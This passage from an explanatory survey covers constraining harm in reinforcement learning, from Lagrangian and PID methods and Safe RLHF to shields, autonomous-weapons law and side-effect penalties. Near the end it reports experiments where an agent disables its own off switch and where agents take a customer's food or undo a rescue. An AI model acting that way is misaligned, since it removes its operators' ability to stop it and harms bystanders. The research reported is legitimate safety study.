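where Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in harm since the last round, or zero if harm fell. The proportional part reacts to today's violation at once and lets go as soon as the violation ends. In the table, K_P is 200 and K_D is zero, and the robot settles at the limit within about seven rounds. The derivative part raises λ while harm is still climbing towards the limit.

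Stooke and colleagues tried this on the simulated robots of Safety Gym, where touching a hazard adds to the cost. With plain multipliers, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most tasks. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot. Updating the plain multiplier faster also reduced the oscillation, but the robots earned less reward because λ kept jumping between extremes.

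Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after extensive tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found PID very sensitive to its three settings. The method it proposes starts with a looser limit, tightens it gradually, and corrects for an estimate of other disturbances to the measured harm. The paper reports cutting the rate of violations by up to 74%.

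### Three meanings of "penalty"

Arguments about penalties and limits often go wrong because people use "penalty" for three different things: a fixed weight on all harm, a charge on harm above a limit, and the adapting multiplier. These lead to different behaviour at the crossing. In the table, H is average harm, d is the limit and J is the task return.

| Penalty | Objective | Best policy at the crossing |
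|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | J − wH | Always cross if w is below 1,111, never if it is above |
| Fixed charge on the excess | J − w·max(0, H − d) | Exactly at the limit for any w above 1,111 |
| Fixed charge on the squared excess | J − w·max(0, H − d)² | A little over the limit for every finite w |
| Adapting multiplier | J − λ(H − d), with λ changing | At the limit, if the oscillation dies out |

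Mathematicians call a penalty proportional to the excess an exact penalty, because some finite weight gives the constrained solution and a larger weight leaves it unchanged. Squaring the excess removes this property, because the square of a tiny excess is so small that the agent always gains more than it loses by going slightly over the limit. Neither penalty fits into an ordinary step-by-step reward, because both depend on the average over many runs.

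Pandit and colleagues use the plain excess to train language models. They prove that the violation stays below ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. (If rewards can also be negative, the weight may have to be twice that.) This guarantee is weaker than exactness because the required weight grows without bound as ε shrinks. In practice, they use a moderate weight and don't calculate R_max. They call harmlessness non-negotiable, but their limit too applies only to average harm.

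A designer can also combine a multiplier with a penalty on the excess. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a squared penalty that applies only during a violation, which makes up for the multiplier's late reaction. The penalty is zero once the agent is within the limit, so the solutions of the original problem stay the same.

### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weighted sum is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They do not object to penalties on the amount by which a limit is exceeded. Their argument covers deep learning in general, and its mathematical core is a very small example.

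Choose x between 0 and π/2, and think of x as a robot's speed, cos x as its delay and sin x as the harm it does. The designer wants as little delay as possible with harm of at most 0.5. Delay falls and harm rises with speed, so the answer is the speed at which harm is exactly 0.5. That is x = π/6, with a delay of 0.87. Now replace the limit with a fixed weight c and minimise

$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

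This curve bulges upwards between the ends of the range, so its lowest point is always at an end. The robot goes at full speed and does the maximum harm if c is below 1, and stands still if c is above 1. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier for this limit, 0.58, results in full speed when the designer uses it as a fixed weight. The plain multiplier update also fails here. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tried, but only with a strong enough proportional term.

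The example is somewhat weaker in a CMDP, where an agent can choose between policies at random. A robot that goes at full speed half the time and stands still the other half does 0.5 harm on average, with an average delay of 0.5 instead of 0.87. A weight of exactly 1 makes this mixture optimal, but it makes every other mixture optimal too, so setting the weight isn't enough to select the one that meets the limit. Gradient training of a neural network may also end up at one extreme.

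Ramirez and colleagues' second argument is that finding the right weight takes more work than setting a limit. In one test, they wanted to train a neural network with half its parameters removed. They started with one weight that kept 25% of the parameters and another that kept 85%, then repeatedly halved the interval between them. They needed seven full training runs to get near 50%, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude landed on the target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% with the nearest fixed weight. They admit that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Neither test involves harm to anyone, but the difficulty should carry over, since a safety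 engineer also has to guess a weight, train, measure and guess again.

The third argument, which seems the most important for harm, is about accountability. A stated level is "a claim about the model that is true or false". Relaxing it is a visible change, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty is the better choice for something the designer merely wants less of, or for something with no natural threshold. Many engineers find fixed weights simple and good enough. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the multiplier added only about 5% and 2% to training time in two tests, and that an acceptable compromise may still miss a requirement. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data, but so may the result of a fixed weight.

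Harm to people fits this scheme awkwardly because it is both subject to a requirement and something to reduce. A company may well have a level of harm that it must not exceed, but fewer injuries are better at every level.

### Limits on a game character

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested both approaches on video game characters, in work done partly at Ubisoft. A character had to reach a goal while meeting three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and have energy left 99% of the time. They first gave each requirement a fixed weight, trying seven values from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it and several also did well on the task. With the lava requirement added, two of 49 runs produced a good character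 that met both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs produced a good character that met them all.

In the constrained version, each harm cost is 1 when the character does the harmful act and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then how often the character does it, so the designer can write the limit as a percentage. This removes much of the guesswork, because a limit on an arbitrary cost score means little until someone has seen typical scores.

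When Roy and colleagues added more limits, they found that a multiplier keeps growing for as long as its limit cannot be met. They demonstrated this by giving a character an impossible limit, not touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew until learning collapsed, and performance did not recover after they replaced the limit with a feasible one. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that the multipliers and the task weight always sum to one.

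The other problem was that a character with five limits met all of them but did not reach its goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and by using that constraint's multiplier to boost the main reward. The character then met all five limits and reached the goal. On a much larger map, a character did the same with four limits after up to 50 million steps.

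This fix needs care when applied to harm, because it gives finishing the task the same priority as sparing people. If the agent can't do both, nothing in the method puts people first. The experiments don't test this case, since the lava hurts only the character. Roy's thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that no way of specifying rewards suits every application.

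### Limits in language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune language models, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Raters agreed more often on helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than on a single overall preference (62%). The researchers then trained a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harm. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones.

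Safe RLHF, a paper on training language models, first sets a limit on the harm score of every answer. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so the paper limits the average score instead. This is a weaker limit than it may seem, because the harm score, unlike a count of injuries, can go below zero. Nine very safe answers at −1 and one harmful answer at +9 average zero, which meets a limit of zero.

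Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of its answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their test prompts. The multiplier doesn't account for the whole drop, because from the second round on the researchers also collected new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using the language model GPT-4 as judge. High and low weights sacrificed one aim to the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier, although a finer search around those values might have narrowed the gap.

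Most later papers try to strengthen the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to single answers and counts one as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a formal guarantee, missing from Safe RLHF, that the finished model meets its limit with high probability. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to multimodal models, which handle more than text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades helpfulness against harm while it generates an answer. In all of them, the limit applies to a cost model's estimate of harm. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe about 86% of the time, so a language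 model can meet its limit and still do more harm than estimated.

### What an average hides

The robot that alternates between full speed and standing still meets its limit on average, but it is still dangerous at full speed. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to CMDPs on these grounds in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. An optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time, because the cautious runs offset the catastrophic ones in the average.

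Researchers trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on the cost of a run. When they applied the limit to the average, the car's mean cost was 24.4, but 36% of runs went over 25, with an average cost of 46. They then limited the expected excess over 25 instead, so that low-cost runs could no longer offset high-cost ones. Only 9% of runs then went over, with an average cost of 31, and the car's return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3. This method requires the agent to keep track of the cost it has already accumulated during a run.

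Another way to control bad runs is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share α of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\right\}$$

One robot might injure a single person in half of its runs, while another injures 50 people in one run out of a hundred and nobody otherwise. Both average 0.5 injuries per run. Over the worst 1% of runs, the average is 1 for the first robot and 50 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 2 accepts the first and rejects the second. The drawback is that training has to rely on rare events. With α at 1%, only one run in a hundred bears directly on the limit.

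Sootla and colleagues compared several kinds of limit on a similar car task. The costs in the table are from training.

| Limit on | Average cost | 90% of runs at or below | 99% of runs at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| The average, plain multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| The average, PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Every run (their own method) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

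The limits on average cost barely changed the bad runs, and with PID the worst 1% of runs were worse than with no limit. Under the CVaR limit, most runs had zero cost, but some were still bad.

Even a limit on every run doesn't control where the harm falls. Suppose a company sends 900 of every thousand trips through a district where its robots injure nobody, and 100 through one where they injure someone on 5% of trips. That makes five injuries per thousand trips, which is within the limit, but all of them happen in the second district. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires safety in every state. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and since a street has infinitely many states, a neural network has to compute them. Using a network makes the oscillation worse, because raising the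 multiplier at a dangerous spot also raises it at safe spots nearby. The paper steadies the training by adding a squared penalty and teaching the network to match a calculated target for each state.

Their theory assumes that every action has a certain outcome. If chance plays any part, there may be no policy that rules out harm from every state, except perhaps staying in the depot. If the designer instead allows a little risk in each state, the implied price of an injury varies from place to place, which brings back the waste at crossings B and C. Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries will object to this, but a pedestrian at the more dangerous crossing can reply that safe streets elsewhere do not protect them.

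### The harm that a limit permits

A limit alone does not penalize harm that stays below it. Suppose the shortcut earned only 0.01 more than the pavement, instead of 10 more. With a limit of five injuries per thousand trips, the best policy would still take the shortcut on five trips out of nine, injuring five people per thousand trips for a total gain of less than 6. A penalty weight of 1,000 would keep the robot on the pavement. This is probably the best argument for keeping a penalty, and a designer can do so without giving up the limit, by subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward and also capping the harm. The penalty then stops the robot from injuring people for trivial gains, and the limit still caps injuries if the penalty is too low.

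Someone also has to choose the limit. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who first ran an agent with no limit, then set their limits based on the cost it accumulated. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it bases the limit on what an unconstrained agent does rather than on what people would accept. Benchmarks have conventional limits. Yu and colleagues, for instance, follow a convention that allows an average cost of 5 in a task called Collateral Damage and 50 in most others.

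Moghimi and Ávila Pires train an agent that takes the limit as an input, so one round of training shows how much reward it would get under many different limits. This can help people choose one. In a task with separate limits for hazards, touching vases and moving them, the agent's reward was about −0.3 when all three limits were zero and 14.2 when each was 15. Such figures are again an exchange rate between harm and reward, but people can see it before they deploy the robot.

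A limit of zero would in theory permit no harm, but it would keep the robot in the depot whenever some risk remained. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' tests, agents trained with a limit of zero still crashed fairly often.

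## The view that some harms should be forbidden or left to human judgement

An agent with a penalty in its reward will injure someone if the gain is large enough, and an agent with a limit on harm may injure people until it reaches that limit. Some designers find both unacceptable when the harm is serious, and want a rule that no amount of reward can outweigh. Other people, many of them lawyers and soldiers, doubt that any rule written in advance can separate acceptable from unacceptable harm, and want a person to judge each case.

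### Ranking safety above the task

A lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A lexicographic agent finds the options with the lowest risk of harm, then chooses the one with the highest task reward from among them. It never adds risk and reward together, so no reward can make up for extra risk.

Suppose the delivery robot has four options:

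| Option | Task reward | Risk of injury | Score with a weight of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 30 | 0.9% | 21 |
| Take the pavement | 20 | 0.01% | 19.9 |
| Use the footbridge | 12 | 0.008% | 11.92 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of 1,000, the robot takes the shortcut. A lexicographic robot stays in the depot, because every other option carries some risk. If the company rules out staying, the lexicographic robot uses the footbridge, which earns 8 less reward than the pavement but avoids two injuries per 100,000 trips. A weighted robot would choose the footbridge over the pavement only with a weight above 400,000. If the footbridge avoided just two injuries per billion trips, the weight would have to exceed four billion. For any fixed list of options, a large enough weight reproduces the lexicographic choice, but no weight does so for every list.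 Skalse and Abate proved that, for whole policies too, a single reward generally cannot express a lexicographic order.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to train such an agent by adapting standard learning algorithms. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each aim. At every step, the training procedure combines the aims in a weighted sum and adjusts the weights, much as a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for harm. The paper proves that the lexicographic version of an algorithm converges under the same conditions as the original. The weights are used only in training, and the designer never has to choose them.

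### Why a strict order needs a tolerance

The main objection is that almost everything a robot does outside the depot carries some risk, so a strict order keeps it inside. Staying inside may also cause harm, since a patient may suffer from the delay if the parcel contains medicine. A robot following the strict order then compares these two small risks and ignores everything else about the trip.

Learned estimates make this worse. A neural network might estimate the risk of one route at 0.0100% and that of another at 0.0101%, with an error far larger than the difference. Exact ties almost never occur, so the task reward almost never affects the choice, and estimation noise determines the robot's route.

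The usual reply is a tolerance. Zoltán Gábor and colleagues proposed one for reinforcement learning in 1998. Applied to risk, it means that the agent treats all risks below a threshold τ as equal. If p is the risk of an option, the agent first looks for the lowest value of

$$\max(p,\tau)$$

and then for the highest task reward among the options that tie. With τ at 0.1%, the depot, the footbridge and the pavement tie, and the robot takes the pavement. With τ at 1%, all four options tie and it takes the shortcut. If every option exceeds the threshold, the robot picks the least risky one.

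The designer has therefore still chosen a number. In this table, a weighted robot also takes the pavement with any weight between about 1,124 and 200,000, so a tolerance of 0.1% and a weight of 10,000 lead to the same behaviour. But if a software error multiplies every task reward by 1,000, the robot with the weight of 10,000 switches to the shortcut, while the robot with the tolerance stays on the pavement. Because rewards are easy to get wrong, this is probably the best practical reason for not trading harm off against reward.

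A tolerance also has drawbacks. As with a harm limit, the robot has no incentive to reduce risk below the threshold, and using the same threshold for all crossings brings back the waste at crossings B and C. Small risks also add up. A robot that takes a 0.1% risk of injuring someone at each of a thousand independent decisions has a 63% chance of injuring at least one person. A designer can instead apply the threshold to the whole run, but that is close to a harm limit.

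Designers can also forbid kinds of action instead of levels of risk. In the warehouse that Leike and colleagues described, the designer could ban pressing the button that disables the interruption. The agent can always obey by leaving the button alone. It can obey any number of such bans at once, as long as doing nothing breaks none of them. But the bans protect people only from actions that someone anticipated.

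### Filters between the agent and the world

Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced for learning agents in 2018, removes unsafe actions before the agent can carry them out. An engineer writes a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. A program marks every state that breaks the rule, then works backwards, adding every state from which the surroundings could force a violation whatever the agent did, until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

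Suppose a robot can change its speed by one at each step and then moves as many cells as its new speed. Braking as hard as it can from a speed of 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1, and stops. If a person is standing in the third cell ahead, a collision is certain, so the shield marks that state as unsafe. If the person is in the fourth cell, the robot can stop just short, but only if it starts braking now, so the shield allows no other action.

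A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe one. Either way, it works from the first day of training, whereas the Minmax method needs accidents to find its penalty. However, the shield's safety guarantee depends on an accurate model. If the model assumes that people stand still and a child runs towards the robot, the guarantee fails. If the model allows people to do anything, there may be no safe state left, and the robot has to stay in the depot. Nils Jansen and colleagues (2020) therefore used shields that estimate the probability of harm and block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available, though somebody has to choose the threshold.

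In 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an "ethical governor" in work for the US Army, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It is a filter between the software that proposes using force and the hardware that would carry it out. The governor allows force only if it violates no prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement and the mission's orders explicitly require it. It also weighs expected civilian harm against military necessity, so the design still includes an exchange rate between the two alongside its prohibitions. An operator can override the governor but must explicitly accept responsibility.

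Arkin argued that robots might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot to protect themselves. This seems possible for some violations. But a rule such as "do not attack civilians" helps only if the system can tell who is a civilian. Arkin's governor needs that information as an input, and much of the case for human judgement is that it is hard to get.

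### Three rules of war

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty on protecting civilians in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law, which includes these treaties. Its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, applies that law to weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention.

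Article 48's rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. No military advantage justifies aiming at civilians, so the rule resembles the top rank of a lexicographic order. People can gain or lose protection quickly. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or can no longer defend themselves. In case of doubt, the treaty requires that a person be treated as a civilian. Objects can change status too. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a military objective only during that use.

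The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects but does not aim at would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Commanders have to judge this before the attack and include foreseeable knock-on effects, such as those of damaging a city's infrastructure. A greater advantage can justify more harm, but the treaty doesn't specify how much more. States disagree about whether to measure the advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. The rule covers only civilians and civilian objects, so a reward function that copied it would not penalize harm to friendly forces or the agent's own team.

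Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose means that keep civilian harm low, cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful, and give warning where circumstances permit. These duties apply even when the expected harm is not excessive, much as a penalty in the reward still applies when harm is below a limit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. This rule compares advantage first and uses harm to break ties, which reverses a lexicographic order that puts harm first.

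### The ICRC's case for human judgement

The ICRC argues that people who switch on an autonomous weapon don't know who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Yet the law, as the ICRC reads it, requires a person to judge whether each strike is lawful. They must therefore judge in advance every strike that could happen across the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC considers this realistic only if very little can change between the judgement and the strike.

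The position paper also holds that assessments of a person's status "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses their protection if they do it to help the enemy but not if they do it for profit, and the sensor readings may be identical in both cases. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, and others regard it as a request to talk. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises their hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is preparing to shoot.

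The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require a person who can supervise them and switch them off in time. Keeping civilians and the weapons apart would reduce harm without requiring anyone to decide how heavily to penalise it.

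The argument about what a commander knows depends on the premise that only a person may judge lawfulness. Without that premise, a weapon that reassessed the scene at the moment of the strike might do better than a commander who had to guess hours earlier. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critiques that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. The argument about formulae is partly a prediction about technology, and "cannot" may be too strong. But it can be a good reason to restrict the weapons that exist now even if it doesn't hold forever.

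States have not settled the matter. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that they left open whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued before the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should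 put hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

### Teaching a program proportionality

Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands has tried, in two papers for a 2026 conference, to do what the ICRC considers impossible. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* describes an attack by four features. Civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which gives 54 possible scenarios. The program labels each scenario proportional or disproportional, and receives a reward of +10 if the label matches a fixed rule based on expert knowledge and −10 if it doesn't.

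In one version, injury means only physical injury, while in the other it includes psychological harm. Maathuis repeats the exercise with two other learning methods in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next. PPO shifts the probability of each answer in small, capped steps.

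| Method | Correct, physical harm only | Correct, psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |

SARSA was right 44% of the time, which is worse than always answering "proportional". By the Q-learning paper's count, 34 of the 54 scenarios are proportional under the expert rule when only physical harm counts, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 63% of the time. SARSA's reward nevertheless settled at about +48 per episode, close to PPO's +52. This is hard to reconcile with its accuracy, because a program that is right 44% of the time loses 1.2 points per answer on average.

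The perfect scores are little evidence of judgement. There were only 54 scenarios, so Q-learning and PPO could store an answer for each one, and the papers report no test on scenarios left out of training. Anyone with the expert rule could fill in the 54 answers by hand. Maathuis acknowledges that the models may be overfitting and suggests adding variables and data.

Counting psychological harm as injury raises the number of scenarios in which an attack is disproportional, and therefore unacceptable, from 20 to 22. Q-learning and PPO learned both versions of the rule without a mistake, so whoever writes the rule has to choose the definition.

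The experiments therefore do not test the ICRC's claim. Before the program starts, someone has graded the deaths as "medium" and the advantage as "high", and has decided which combinations are excessive. The ICRC wants a person to make those judgements on the spot. One merit of writing the rule out is that a lawyer can go through all 54 lines and object to a particular one.

The program loses 10 points for approving a disproportionate attack, the same as for rejecting a proportionate one. This flaw makes no difference in the table, where every label is certain. But if the program were unsure, it would score best by approving any attack that was more likely than not to be proportionate. The penalty for a wrong approval would have to be 1,970 points, with the other rewards unchanged, for the program to approve only attacks that it was at least 99% certain were proportionate.

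### A friendly-fire incident

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement using a case in which his own failed. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

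Ramos concedes that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting the machine decide. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to cause mistakes. In close ground combat, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he believes that telling these apart takes an understanding of intent and context that computation cannot provide.

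The incident gives only limited support to this view. Ramos had every reason to spare his own men, so a heavier penalty for friendly fire would have changed nothing. His information was all wrong in the same direction. If three sources each err 10% of the time and independently, all three are wrong once in a thousand cases, but if they share one mistaken assumption, such as where their own side is, they can all be wrong one time in ten. A machine with the same inputs might have fired too. The only decision-maker in this case was a person, who got it wrong, so the case doesn't compare a person with a machine.

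CNA (2018), a US research organisation, reports that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. It concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the risk to civilians. CNA found it more effective to move some critical tasks to the planning stage, so that operators had fewer decisions to make during combat. International forces in Afghanistan changed their procedures in this way from 2009. The ICRC would add that planning alone is not enough, since attackers must still be able to call off an attack when circumstances change.

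Ramos's case better supports naming a responsible person for every use of force. He could explain what he had believed and accept responsibility, and his commander knew whom to ask. But the case doesn't show whether that person or a machine is better at recognising who is there.

A designer who wants to leave hard cases to a person also has to make the agent recognise them. A delivery robot could stop and call its operator whenever it estimates the risk of injury at more than 0.1%, but the designer would still have to choose that threshold. The robot in Tallinn would probably not have called anyone under this rule, because it had read the red light as green.

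## Whether to penalise named harms or side effects in general

Penalties, limits and prohibitions on specific harms miss any harm that nobody thought to name. The designer of a delivery robot will list collisions with pedestrians, but may not think of a blocked wheelchair ramp, or of a bus that has to brake hard, as happened in Tallinn. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) object in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that adding a penalty for each new kind of bad behaviour is tedious and misses every side effect that nobody has foreseen or observed. They compare this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Some researchers therefore penalise the agent for side effects in general, so that nobody has to list them.

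### The baseline and the measure of change

A general charge compares the world with a baseline, which is the course of events that the designer treats as normal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how much they differ and β is the penalty weight. The charge applies to intended effects too, but the task reward usually covers those. An omelette earns enough to pay for the broken eggs, whereas walking through a vase saves only a few steps.

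The simplest measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead looks at how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily an agent in state x can get to state y:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

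N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r equal to 1, R is the probability of ever arriving. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

A room with ten vases, each either intact or broken, has 1,024 possible states. An agent that hasn't broken anything can reach all of them. Breaking one vase puts half of the states permanently out of reach, so with γ_r at 1 the measure rises to 0.5. Breaking a second brings it to 0.75. The measure increases with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds only 0.001.

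Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this idea in attainable utility preservation. They replace the states with a set of other reward functions and ask how well the agent could do on each:

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|$$

V_r(s) is the highest return the agent could get from state s if r were its reward. The absolute value penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which matters for the operator's safety. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its own off switch, using a world in which the agent did nothing as the baseline. When they counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch under both measures, since it lost no options by staying on. When they also counted gains, it left the switch alone. However, penalising every gain also discourages useful changes.

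The future-task method starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. The method adds a bonus for keeping future tasks possible:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to finish it from s. D(s) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. Every state of the world is an equally likely goal.

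### Interference with other people

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show how penalising irreversible change can go wrong. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can take either of two equally long routes, one of which knocks the dish off the belt.

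If the baseline is the agent's starting state, a dish eaten by the customer counts as irreversible damage, even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent earns the same task reward whether or not it takes the customer's food, so even a small penalty for the eaten dish leads it to take the food away. This happened with both relative reachability and attainable utility, even at the best of the eight penalty weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone.

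The remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened without the agent. In the inaction baseline, the agent has done nothing since the start, so the customer still eats the dish and the agent gains nothing by saving it. But this baseline creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second grid world, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

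The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent therefore receives the penalty for each action once, when it takes the action, and undoing the effect later does not cancel that penalty. The table gives the results for relative reachability with a discount factor below 1.

| Baseline | Takes the customer's food | Puts the rescued vase back |
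|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

Some harm comes later than the action that causes it. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, but it will break when it lands no matter what the agent does next. The stepwise method therefore compares a simulated future in which the agent does nothing after its latest action with one in which it skips that action too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, and penalises the agent for the average of the negative changes across a set of imagined situations.

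Doing nothing can be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would then not be penalised for spilling a passenger's coffee. By the same reasoning, it might not be penalised for injuring the passenger if the crash would have been worse. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but designers would then have to write a different baseline for each kind of agent.

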